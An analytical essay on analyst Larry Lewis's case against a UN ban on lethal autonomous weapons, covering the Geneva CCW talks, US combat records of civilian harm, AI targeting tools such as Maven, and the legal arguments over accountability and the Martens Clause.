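# Larry Lewis on banning lethal autonomous weapons and the UN debate in Geneva

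## The UN debate and where Lewis stands in it

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether to ban such weapons, regulate them, or rely on the existing laws of war. According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, more than a decade of talks has brought limited progress. Larry Lewis, an American analyst who studies how armies come to kill civilians by mistake, took part in the talks first as a member of the US delegation and later as an outside expert. He opposes a ban on humanitarian grounds, which are also the campaigners' main grounds for wanting one.

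States have never agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), some delegations thought they needed at least a working definition before they could deal with the risks, while others saw no reason to wait for one. A definition is hard to agree on partly because autonomy comes in degrees. A single weapon may navigate by itself, pick out targets with some help and fire only on command.

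### A forum where one state can say no

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. In a guide for diplomats, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against autonomous weapons, notes that the treaty has 127 parties, which leaves out 66 UN members. The institute also criticizes the forum for considering only international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and so largely ignoring human rights and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. This criticism is slightly unfair to the 2018 delegates, who listed acquisition by terrorists as a risk.

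Since 2017 the CCW states have discussed the subject in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of government delegations, though the Red Cross, campaign groups and academics can also attend and speak. In 2018 it met for five days in April and five in August, chaired by the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill.

The GGE cannot make a treaty by itself. It would first have to recommend negotiations, and the annual meeting of CCW states would then have to agree to them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out in *UN seeks to retain human control over force* (2018) that the group's mandate requires it to work and adopt its report by consensus, so a single state can stop the process before anyone has drafted any treaty text.

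Acheson (2018), in *New law needed now*, a running commentary on the August 2018 talks from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, wrote that the United States and Russia had announced they would reject both a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty and a political declaration. By Acheson's count, most governments wanted a treaty, some wanted a declaration and a handful wanted only to keep talking. Acheson (2018), in *Mind the downward spiral*, reported that delegates argued until after one o'clock on Saturday morning and could agree only to recommend continuing in 2019 under the existing mandate, which was the outcome the handful wanted. Acheson is a campaigner, but the Arms Control Association's more detached *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* also reports that delegations could agree on little. Virtually all of them affirmed that humans should keep ultimate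 control over weapons, but they agreed on nothing further except more talks.

### The camps of 2018

Lewis sorted the states into three groups in *Redefining Human Control*, a paper his employer, CNA, published in March 2018. Some governments saw potential benefits in LAWS and thought IHL already dealt with them sufficiently. Others wanted additional steps to ensure oversight and safety. About two dozen wanted a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits the weapons before they come into wide use.

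Lewis's count of the ban's supporters was correct at the time. Austria, China, Colombia and Djibouti joined them in April, which brought the total counted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to 26. China, however, wanted to ban only the use of these weapons and leave countries free to develop and produce them. Human Rights Watch, which later counted 30 states that had called for a ban since 2013, found China's position unsurprising because the country was so advanced in pursuing such weapons.

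The figure of two dozen understates the support for new law, though. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure "meaningful human control" over a weapon's critical functions, which are selecting and attacking targets. The African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement, two large blocs, also called for negotiations, and the Campaign counted more than 100 countries in favor of new international law of some kind. In the Campaign's view, a treaty that required truly meaningful control would amount to a ban. But states disagree about what meaningful control requires, and a treaty with a loose standard could permit many of the weapons that the Campaign wants to prevent.

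Lewis's middle group included governments with quite different aims. It covered any state that wanted binding rules on human control but no outright ban, as well as France and Germany, which proposed a political declaration with no legal force. Acheson listed Australia, Belgium, Sweden, Switzerland and several other states as supporters of the Franco-German proposal. The Campaign listed France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as the five governments that had explicitly refused in April to negotiate new law.

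The United States and Russia were the firmest of the states that considered existing law sufficient. Acheson summed up their answer as "apply and comply", meaning that states should agree that IHL covers autonomous weapons and then obey it. Ayman Sorour of the NGO Protection replied in the August debate that there had been clear violations of IHL in the recent wars in Syria and Yemen, some by states that now called it sufficient.

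On 29 August 2018, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by then a coalition of 76 organisations in 32 countries, called on the GGE to recommend a mandate to negotiate a ban treaty, and on the CCW states to adopt that mandate at their annual meeting in November. In the Campaign's *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), its coordinator, Mary Wareham, told delegates that "nothing less than a ban treaty" would do. She dismissed greater transparency, codes of conduct and "meek political declarations" as insufficient, and said that requests for more time increasingly sounded like excuses. Human Rights Watch (2017), a co-founder of the Campaign, had already rejected best practices and better weapons reviews as a response, arguing that such measures presuppose that states will build the weapons and that they delay a ban.

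That objection applies directly to Lewis, because best practices are most of what he proposes.

### Lewis's career and his employer

Lewis has a doctorate in physical chemistry and worked for more than twenty years at CNA (Center for Naval Analyses), a not-for-profit research organisation. He spent a decade studying real operations for the Pentagon's "lessons learned" programme, according to his CNA staff profile, *Larry Lewis*. With Sarah Sewall he wrote the Joint Civilian Casualty Study of 2010 for American commanders including David Petraeus, who called it the first comprehensive assessment of the problem of civilian protection. He then advised the State Department's human rights bureau under President Obama and sat on the US delegation to the CCW talks on LAWS. By early 2018 he was back at CNA, running its new Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence.

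CNA works under contract to the US Navy, and both papers Lewis published on the subject in 2018 carry the same government contract number. Both also carry a notice that the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily reflect those of CNA or the Department of the Navy. Readers may fairly wonder how far an analyst on a military contract would go in opposing military technology. It is some reassurance that Lewis has publicly criticised the US government. In 2018 he said the steps the State Department was citing in defence of Saudi Arabia's air war in Yemen were not the kind that reduce civilian casualties, and in December 2019 he wrote that the Pentagon had done little to keep its promises on AI safety.

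Lewis's vocabulary is close to the US government's. He wants the talks to concentrate on "inadvertent engagements", attacks that mistakenly hit civilians or friendly forces. In a working paper for the August 2018 session, the US government (2018) explained that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, is meant to minimise "unintended engagements". If the GGE had taken Lewis's advice, it would have focused on a concern that US policy already addressed.

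### His position from March 2018 to January 2020

*Redefining Human Control* opens by objecting that four years of CCW meetings had treated the risks of LAWS largely as a matter of theory. Lewis wrote that many participants had put their faith in human control over the "trigger-pull decision", his term for the final decision to attack a particular target. He thought that faith was misplaced because combat records show that people at the trigger also make fatal mistakes. He asked the CCW to shift its discussions from human control to preventing inadvertent engagements, because human control is a process and the outcome everyone says they want is fewer civilians killed.

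Lewis wants to keep human control but spread it over the whole targeting process, from planning and intelligence to approval and firing. The Geneva delegates' view of control was less narrow than he suggested, or soon became so. The United Nations report on the 2018 session lists six stages at which people and machines interact, from political direction before the weapon's development to an assessment after its use. The International Committee of the Red Cross had its own three-stage scheme, as Lewis acknowledged, but it still thought that someone would probably have to control the last step as well.

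Unlike the states that were content with the law, Lewis wrote that compliance with IHL is "necessary but not sufficient". He used self-driving cars as an example. An early study had found them five times more likely than ordinary cars to be in a crash, although none of the crashes was their fault. The cars followed the rules but could not anticipate drivers who did not. Lewis concluded that autonomous weapons need the equivalent of defensive driving. The analogy is clear but weak as evidence, because the study dates from 2015, when few such cars were on the road, and because drivers, unlike enemies in war, are not trying to trick other vehicles into crashing.

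Lewis calls the extra protection a safety net. It consists of battlefield habits, such as tactical patience and a second look for unnoticed civilians; national policies on buying and using LAWS; and new testing methods, since the old ones do not suit systems that change as they learn. He also wants states to begin where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, under water or in air defence, and move to harder settings only after they have learned from the easy ones. A government could adopt all of these measures while negotiating a treaty to ban whatever remained too dangerous. The GGE noted that the options before it were not necessarily mutually exclusive.

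Lewis recommended that the CCW discuss software that shapes an attack without being a weapon, such as the software in the Pentagon's Project Maven that labels what a drone's camera sees. A human still decides to fire, but may trust the label too much. The Campaign's proposed ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover such software.

The March paper recommends a different agenda for the talks but does not argue directly against a treaty. Lewis's opposition to a ban became explicit the next month. On 10 April 2018, during the GGE's spring session, he spoke in Geneva at an event on military targeting with Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch doctoral researcher, and Matthew King, a US Air Force lawyer. According to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), Lewis described two operations in which bad judgement had led to unwanted deaths and argued that broader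 human involvement may work better than a human decision at the last moment. The speakers then took the audience through hypothetical missions with LAWS to give them a sense of the decisions involved. Two days later, CNA (2018) said in a news release that Lewis believes it would be "a mistake" to ban LAWS entirely, which leaves open what he would think of a narrower prohibition.

Lewis (2018) returned to the subject just before the August session in *AI and Autonomy in War*. He argued that most of the dangers people commonly fear from AI in war pose little real risk on the battlefield, because the fears either assume more than the technology can do or overlook the larger process in which armies use their weapons. He compared the international debate to the oil company BP, whose chief executive made staff put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded.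 But he granted that the fears were not baseless and could prompt a needed debate about ethics.

On 29 August his centre spoke last in the day's debate on policy options, after the Campaign, Human Rights Watch and a dozen or so other organisations, according to the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Lewis told the delegates that progress had stalled because the problem had not been defined clearly enough, and that governments and campaigners were "still talking past one another". At least one observer, Surber (2018), had the same impression and called for "dialogue instead of monologues" in *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts*. The campaigners who spoke before Lewis disagreed. Human Rights Watch (2018) said that states had been describing the problems for five years and that it was time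 to act.

The events of that week support the campaigners' account of the deadlock. Two governments had said in advance that they would refuse even a non-binding declaration, and because decisions required consensus, a sharper definition of the problem would not have overcome their opposition. Lewis's diagnosis better fits the argument over human control, where delegations agreed on the phrase but meant different things by it.

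His best-known statement came in a January 2020 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Killer robots reconsidered: Could AI weapons actually save lives?" In a passage that Slashdot's *Killer Robots Reconsidered* reproduces, he wrote that supporters of a UN ban are "in some respects raising a false alarm". He based this on his analysis of more than 1,000 incidents in which civilians had died. Soldiers had made two general kinds of mistake, either missing signs that civilians were present or attacking civilians they took for combatants. He argued that AI could help to prevent both.

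In March 2018 Lewis had mostly asked how to make autonomous weapons safe enough, but now he stressed that they might make war safer for civilians than it is today. He still hedged, using "may", "could" and "in some respects". He was not proposing to replace people with machines, and in November 2018 he had said that the most humanitarian outcome would come from using the strengths of both. His example in the *Bulletin* was a ground-launched munition that looks for its target with its own sensors and deactivates itself if it does not find it. Lewis offers this weapon as a protection for civilians, but under the Campaign's definition it could well fall under the ban because it picks out its own target after launch.

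## What combat records show about human control

Lewis's argument starts from the mistakes people make while in control. His 2018 paper for CNA, *Redefining Human Control*, describes six of them in detail, three in which US forces in Afghanistan attacked civilians and three in which US forces in Iraq attacked their own side.

Lewis found that about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan came from misidentification, in which soldiers attack civilians they believe to be a valid target. This differs from collateral damage, as civilian deaths in war are often thought of, where an army hits a real target and kills bystanders it had not noticed. Precision weapons do not prevent misidentification, because the soldiers have chosen the wrong target. In May 2011, soldiers at a post in Kunar province that had been attacked every day for a week saw figures digging on a nearby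 ridge, one of them apparently with a weapon slung across the back. Their commander approved an attack in self-defence. It killed one girl and wounded four, aged 6 to 17. They had been cutting grass with metal sickles, and the soldiers had taken them for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass.

Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 US casualties, or 17 percent, in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003. According to Lewis, US aircraft killed at least ten Marines in a single attack at Nasiriyah, after the pilots had heard that no friendly forces were north of a certain bridge. That attack seems to account for more than half of the 19, so the 17 percent figure depends heavily on one incident.

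### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Lewis used the same strike in his paper and in his April 2018 talk in Geneva. (CNA's news release about the talk misdates the strike to 2003.) Early on the morning of the strike, a US Special Forces team flew into western Uruzgan with Afghan soldiers and police to search an area. A Predator drone and a gunship supported them. While the team waited for daylight, it received intelligence that an attack was coming. The drone's crew then saw two SUVs driving towards the team and assumed they carried enemy fighters.

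The drone crew watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours. A pickup truck joined the vehicles, which changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the team. Imagery analysts at another site were watching the same video and described it in less alarming terms than the drone crew did to the team. The analysts also reported children. But they could reach the team only through the drone crew, and the team, which had to decide whether to attack, never heard about the children.

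Helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles and then rockets at the people around them. When the pilots saw people running in brightly coloured clothes, which in Afghanistan usually means women, they stopped firing and radioed that they might have hit civilians. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

Lewis makes a good point that a rule requiring a human decision before every attack would have changed nothing here, since several people took part in this decision and had hours to make it. But the analysts did recognise the children, and the pilots, who were the last people able to stop the attack, did so when they saw the clothes. A weapon that selected its own targets would have needed some substitute for the pilots' judgement.

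Records of fatal errors also leave out the cases in which last-minute judgement prevented one, so they can show how human judgement fails but not how often. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes two such cases. In one, a car ignored a warning flare at a checkpoint. A soldier noticed that the air was hazy and fired a second flare instead of shooting, and the driver stopped. In the other, a helicopter crew saw two people who seemed to be burying a bomb in a road, flew round for a better view and found that they were children.

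### Control before the trigger

Lewis illustrates his case for spreading control over the whole targeting process with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. On 2 April 2003, two US Navy jets were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad when a Patriot unit's computer misclassified the leading one as a ballistic missile heading for the area the unit was defending. The operator switched the launchers to "operate" without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. Lewis lists several earlier points at which people could have prevented this:

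- Planners chose to put Patriot units in that area, the Karbala Gap.
- Planners did not set up corridors for aircraft flying back to base.
- The crew of an early-warning plane had identified the jets as friendly but did not work with the other units towards a shared picture of the sky.
- The Patriot operators did not check their own sensor data against the other information available, because their training and doctrine did not stress it.
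- The unit did not communicate its decision to a higher headquarters, which might have known more.

A debate about the final decision can miss much of what is on this list. The Patriot case is awkward for an opponent of a ban, though, because the computer made the first error when it misidentified its target, and it then fired before anyone could correct it. Lewis points out that the Patriot's functions were automated rather than autonomous, but of his six incidents, this one comes closest to involving a LAWS.

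Others had already proposed looking beyond the last step. The Red Cross's three-stage scheme covers development, activation and operation. Merel Ekelhof, who spoke alongside Lewis in Geneva, goes further in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), arguing that military targeting practice should be the core of any analysis of meaningful human control. She takes NATO's targeting process as her model, which includes planning well before anyone activates a weapon. Lewis adds that US doctrine already defines control as a set of functions such as planning, direction and deconfliction.

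His best evidence that earlier control saves lives comes from Afghanistan. The NATO-led force there had been trying to reduce civilian casualties since 2005, with new rules for approving operations and two versions of a directive from its commander, but high-casualty incidents had continued. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, these measures failed because the military assumed the problem was collateral damage, when about half the time it was misidentification.

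In May 2009 an incident at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by US estimates. The force's new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, then gave much higher priority to protecting the population. Planners began to consider the risk to civilians before an operation and to look for safer tactics, such as posting snipers in advance so that troops would need less artillery and bombing. Surveillance teams learned what normal life looked like in a place so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat. The changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

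Civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and kept falling. Harm per operation also fell wherever analysts could measure it, so the improvement was probably not due only to fewer operations. Lewis found no sign that friendly casualties rose or that missions succeeded less often. However, CNA was assessing changes that its own analysts had helped to bring about, and it had no comparison group of units that had not made the changes. Even so, the improvement occurred in an actual war, and few proposals in the Geneva talks have comparable evidence to support them.

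But throughout these reforms, which added human control at the beginning of the targeting process, a person still decided whether to fire. The force's experience supports Lewis's advice to control the whole process, but it gives no reason to think that an army could safely do without the last human decision.

### Ten times the rate

When Lewis compared armed drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan, he found that drones had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents. Many people had praised drones for their precision, and one author had called them the most humane form of warfare ever. Lewis blamed the targeting process. Drone operations had a complicated chain of command, and information did not pass easily between its parts. The forces using drones had also become complacent because the cameras were good and the weapons precise, and had adopted inadequate procedures.

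Lewis says in a footnote that the finding was specific to that period and operational context. This caveat should be more prominent, because readers could easily take the ratio as a general fact about drones. *Redefining Human Control* doesn't give the numbers of strikes or incidents behind the ratio. Lewis and Ilachinski note, also in a footnote, that such rates depend on the environment, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. If drones flew more difficult missions than manned aircraft, that would explain some of the gap.

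The same problem affects Lewis's proposed test for LAWS, which compares their rate of inadvertent engagements with that of other weapons. If an army used an autonomous weapon mostly at sea, where civilians are rare, and sent human crews mostly into towns, the difference in rates could reflect where each was used.

| Invented figures | Autonomous weapon | Human crews |
|---|---|---|
| At sea | 9 mistaken attacks in 900 (1%) | 1 in 200 (0.5%) |
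| In towns | 20 in 100 (20%) | 80 in 800 (10%) |
| All attacks | 29 in 1,000 (2.9%) | 81 in 1,000 (8.1%) |

The autonomous weapon looks almost three times as safe overall, even though it is twice as dangerous in each setting. This matters because Lewis wants states to introduce LAWS first where civilians are rare, and comparing totals would then make the new weapons look safer than they are. A fair comparison has to match similar missions, which requires more detailed records than most armies keep or publish.

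None of Lewis's data come from LAWS. The drones in his comparison had human pilots, and the soldiers in Kunar and Uruzgan had ordinary weapons. His records establish that people make mistakes, but to show that machines would make fewer, he would need records of machines doing the same job. Autonomous weapons are now reaching armies, but some of them have a much easier task. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects drones and aims guns at them automatically. Its performance against drones will provide little evidence of whether a machine can distinguish civilians from fighters.

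### AI as a second pair of eyes

After 2018 Lewis spent more of his time on how AI could prevent the errors he had catalogued. His January 2020 article drew on a review of over 1,000 incidents, which had grown to about 2,000 by the time he wrote with Andrew Ilachinski, a CNA colleague. They divided misidentification into two types. Soldiers may misread how civilians look or behave, or they may attach correct information about an enemy to the wrong person, as when a surveillance team loses track of a fighter's car and follows a family's instead. They found that collateral damage came mostly from things the attackers had not anticipated, such as people walking into the target area at the last moment.

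Lewis and Ilachinski proposed software for several of these problems. Drone operators tend to zoom in on the target just before firing, so one program would warn them if someone new had entered the area. Another would compare recent images of a site with those planners had used to estimate civilian casualties. Others would detect when a tracked vehicle had been swapped for another, or recognise a red cross on a roof. In 2023, CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorted the incidents into 12 pathways to harm and concluded that AI could at least partly address each of them.

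All of these programs give warnings and none needs to fire a weapon, so a state could ban LAWS and still adopt them all. The proposals are a good argument for this kind of military AI but a weak one against a ban, although the *Bulletin* article presents the two arguments together.

Lewis and Ilachinski also had two reservations. In 2022, they thought AI was poorly suited to finding alternative tactics or planning an operation so that less force would be needed, the sort of measures that had helped in Afghanistan. AI has since become much more capable at open-ended planning. Their second reservation is less dated. They did not see militaries anywhere trying to acquire equipment for its value in protecting civilians, and they called the remaining obstacle "a matter of will".

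Maven, the US military's main AI targeting system, correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are two years old and measure recognition of objects, not harm to civilians. A fairly inaccurate program could still be useful as a second check if it caught errors that people missed, but if it also raised many false alarms, operators would soon ignore it.

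### Control over each attack

The campaigners accept that people make mistakes but argue that each attack still needs a human decision. In a statement to the GGE, Human Rights Watch (2018) said that humans should control the selection and engagement of targets in individual attacks, partly because nobody can program a machine in advance for every situation it may encounter. Weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage requires judgement about the particular case. The organisation added that it would be legally difficult, and often unfair, to hold a person responsible for an autonomous weapon's unforeseeable actions.

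The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists and scholars in the same camp, came closer to answering Lewis directly. ICRAC (2018) set out three conditions that every attack should ideally meet. A commander or operator should have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes since the attack was planned. Someone should actively think about the attack, with enough time to consider the target and the likely harm. And there should be a way to abort the attack quickly. ICRAC also warned against mistaking weapons reviews and good design for human control, which is a fair objection to Lewis's habit of counting almost any human decision in the process as human control.

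By ICRAC's standard, human control was missing in both Uruzgan and the Patriot shootdown. The team in Uruzgan did not know about the children, and the Patriot operator left only a few seconds between his order and the launch. So Lewis's incidents count against a weak version of human control, in which a person merely approves the shot, but much less against the version ICRAC wants. Lewis could reply that hardly any army has full awareness of the target area in every attack, and that ICRAC's conditions, taken literally, would rule out much of existing artillery and air power.

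The two sides also make different claims about human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons cannot understand the subtle clues that reveal a person's intentions. In 2017, an observer at the talks raised a similar worry, that LAWS would not notice that an apparent combatant was mentally ill. Lewis answered that US soldiers in Afghanistan had several times killed people who seemed to be a threat and turned out to be mentally ill or impaired. This shows that the human check is unreliable, but an unreliable check may still be worth having. Lewis's records show that human control over the trigger is not sufficient to protect civilians, but they do not refute the campaigners' claim that it is necessary.

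### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, while a UN mission later reported 157. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that more than 120 of the dead were children. The missile was not a lethal autonomous weapon, but US forces were using Maven on a large scale to choose targets, and Maven grew out of the project that Lewis had urged the CCW to discuss in 2018.

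The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI, according to American press reports from September 2026 summarised in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

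This is very close to what Lewis had warned about. As in Uruzgan, the people choosing the target did not know the truth, though someone else did. As with the drones, confidence in the technology made people careless about the process around it. A ban on LAWS would not have covered Maven, and a human seems to have made the final decision. David Petraeus, one of the commanders for whom Lewis had co-written the 2010 civilian casualty study, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry, and AI's exact role remained unresolved.

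Minab is less encouraging for Lewis's hopes that AI will protect civilians. In 2022 he and Ilachinski proposed using software to spot when a site has changed since planners last assessed it. Some staff in Minab assumed that the software was already doing this. The proposal may still be a good idea. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. It argued that AI would probably have caught the error if anyone had used it to compare the images. The September findings make that account look too favorable to the technology, but Central Command evidently agrees with part of it. After the strike it tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

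AI may also increase the number of attacks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that AI may produce more targets rather than more accurate targeting, and cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in the war. That total does not show how many of the deaths involved AI, or how many there would have been without it. But the argument exposes a gap in Lewis's proposed measure. If software halved the rate of mistaken attacks but led an army to attack three times as often, the number of mistaken attacks would rise by half.

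## Lewis's answers to the legal and moral case for a ban

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if the machines killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. Campaigners argue that the weapons offend the public conscience and that nobody would be held responsible for crimes committed with them, and some worry more that the weapons will be cheap than that they will be inaccurate. Lewis replied to these objections in his August 2018 paper, *AI and Autonomy in War*. Several of his replies depend on his belief that AI with general, human-like abilities was many decades away, if it was possible at all.

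### The Martens Clause

The drafters of the 1899 Hague Convention wrote the Martens Clause to settle a dispute about civilians who take up arms against an occupying army. The clause keeps people under the protection of "the laws of humanity" and the "public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Later treaties repeat it, including Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that existing law does not address the special problems of autonomous weapons, so lawyers must consider humanity and public conscience when they judge whether the weapons are legal. It argues that both favour a ban.

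Lewis describes three readings of the clause. The narrowest treats it as a leftover from a time when the laws of war had more gaps. The middle reading treats it as an aid to interpreting existing rules and a reminder that a weapon is not automatically allowed just because no treaty forbids it. The broadest treats it as a source of law, so a weapon could be illegal simply because it offends the public conscience. According to Lewis, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia hold one of the first two readings. He still assumes the broadest reading for the sake of argument, although it is the most favorable to his opponents.

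Even then, Lewis finds no prohibition. The weapons are too new for states to have developed customs against them. He interprets the laws of humanity as forbidding harm that brings no definite military advantage, which would limit how armies use the weapons but would not forbid armies to have them.

The remaining argument for a ban appeals to public conscience. Human Rights Watch had cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with a view opposed fully autonomous weapons. The figure was 73 percent among active-duty military personnel. Lewis answers that poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question, and that opinions can change, since people once feared telephones and computers too. He takes the second point from Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who himself thinks the weapons are unethical. Both men prefer an open debate in which every side has to give reasons.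 Lewis adds that UN General Assembly resolutions, especially unanimous ones, might count as evidence of public conscience.

Lewis is right that a poll cannot make a weapon illegal, but Human Rights Watch only asked states to take public views into account and said that the reactions raised "serious concerns" under the clause. His comparison with telephones is also doubtful. People stopped fearing telephones once they found them harmless, whereas someone who objects to a machine deciding to kill is not mistaken about what the machine does.

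The opposition has also lasted. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who campaigns for a treaty, cites a later poll that found 61 percent of adults across 28 countries in favour of a ban. He also quotes the chairman of the arms maker BAE Systems, who in 2016 called it "fundamentally wrong" to delegate kill decisions to machines, and the vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who told Congress much the same in 2017. Their statements count against Sparrow's worry that experts might side with the most technologically advanced nations. This opposition doesn't prove that the weapons are already illegal, but states can ban things that are legal, and public revulsion is an ordinary reason for doing so.

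Lewis's reading of the laws of humanity also leaves out much of what campaigners mean by humanity. ICRAC (2018) told the August session that no machine can recognise a human being as a human being, and that a decision to end a life can be justified only if a human makes it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that the weapons reduce people to data points. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a similar view, and its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

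Lewis doesn't answer this objection, and lower error rates would not resolve it. In March 2018 he had written that he would not try to settle the morality of LAWS. Defenders of the weapons can fairly say that an artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims either, and that a person decides to launch an autonomous weapon just as a person decides to fire a shell. But the two people differ in how much they know about who will die.

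### Who answers for a mistake

A crime usually requires both an act and a guilty state of mind. Human Rights Watch argues that an autonomous weapon could commit the act but could not have the state of mind. Its commander would not have ordered the particular attack, and its programmers might not have been able to foresee it. The law does hold commanders responsible for subordinates' crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but a machine's error is not a crime. Victims could try to sue, though in the United States the government and its arms contractors are largely immune.

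Lewis answers that this gap would exist only if a general AI were making its own decisions on the battlefield. A narrow AI, which performs a specific task, cannot wilfully commit a war crime, so he treats it like a cruise missile or a guided bomb. After a tragedy, investigators would look first at the operator and then up the chain of command. They would hold the decision-maker responsible for a malfunction "if the fault could have been anticipated".

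That condition is a problem for his argument, because later in the same paper he warns that AI systems can be black boxes whose behavior cannot be fully predicted, and that a system that keeps learning may differ in combat from the one the testers approved. The less predictable a weapon is, the more of its faults nobody could have anticipated, and under Lewis's rule nobody would be held responsible for those. So the gap in responsibility does not depend on general AI. GIGA, a German research institute, similarly argues that commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers share responsibility for these weapons, and that perhaps none of them understands or controls the system well enough to be blamed.

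Russell reports a better defence, that criminal intent and criminal negligence leave no room for a new gap between them. On this view, a commander who releases a weapon without being able to predict what it will do has already been negligent. The argument holds however clever the machine is. In practice, though, a court would have to convict an officer for using a weapon that the officer's own government had tested, approved and issued, which few courts seem likely to do.

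### General AI is no longer distant

Lewis answered both the accountability gap and the fear that AI will destroy the world by arguing that general AI was far off. He granted that Elon Musk's warning about an "immortal dictator" was potentially true, but said such machines would remain science fiction for the near future. He cited one researcher's estimate that general AI might be 50 to 250 years away. His example of narrow AI was AlphaGo, a program that had beaten human champions at Go but would have had to start from scratch if the size of the board had changed.

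Eight years later, Lewis's forecast that armies would use only narrow AI has failed. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites reports that US forces in the Iran campaign relied on Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built into it, to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Claude is a general-purpose language model, and models like it also work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves. Lewis had described general AI as a system that handles many kinds of mental task and copes with very varied information, and Claude is much closer to that than to a Go program.

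Lewis's accountability argument still partly holds. His idea of general AI combined broad abilities with a will of its own, and only a machine with a will could choose to commit a war crime. Officers who approve a model's suggested targets remain responsible, however broad the model's abilities are. The argument is weaker for an AI that attacks without approval. People value a general-purpose agent because it can handle situations its makers did not plan for, but this also means its makers cannot anticipate all its faults. Lewis wrote that the implications would have to be considered under international humanitarian law if general AI arrived, so his reasoning now gives states grounds to re-examine the law.

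### Telling civilians from combatants

Campaigners doubt that a machine could reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, or notice that a fighter is surrendering. Human Rights Watch thought proportionality would be even harder for a machine to judge. The legal test is whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack in the conditions at that moment, but a commander may release an autonomous weapon long before it attacks.

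Lewis first answers that a weapon's ability to discriminate depends on the setting. A system that easily tells a hypersonic missile from an airliner may be useless at telling an insurgent from a villager who carries a gun for self-defence. He argues that an army should certify such a system only for use against missiles, and that the legal review of new weapons should block any system that can't discriminate in any setting.

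Human Rights Watch replies that armies do not limit weapons to the settings used to justify them. Defenders of cluster munitions used to cite strikes on isolated desert targets, but armies used them widely in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Lewis's paper gives this argument some support. He reports that US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes used unfamiliar systems in ways their designers had not intended. He regards this as a problem to solve through training.

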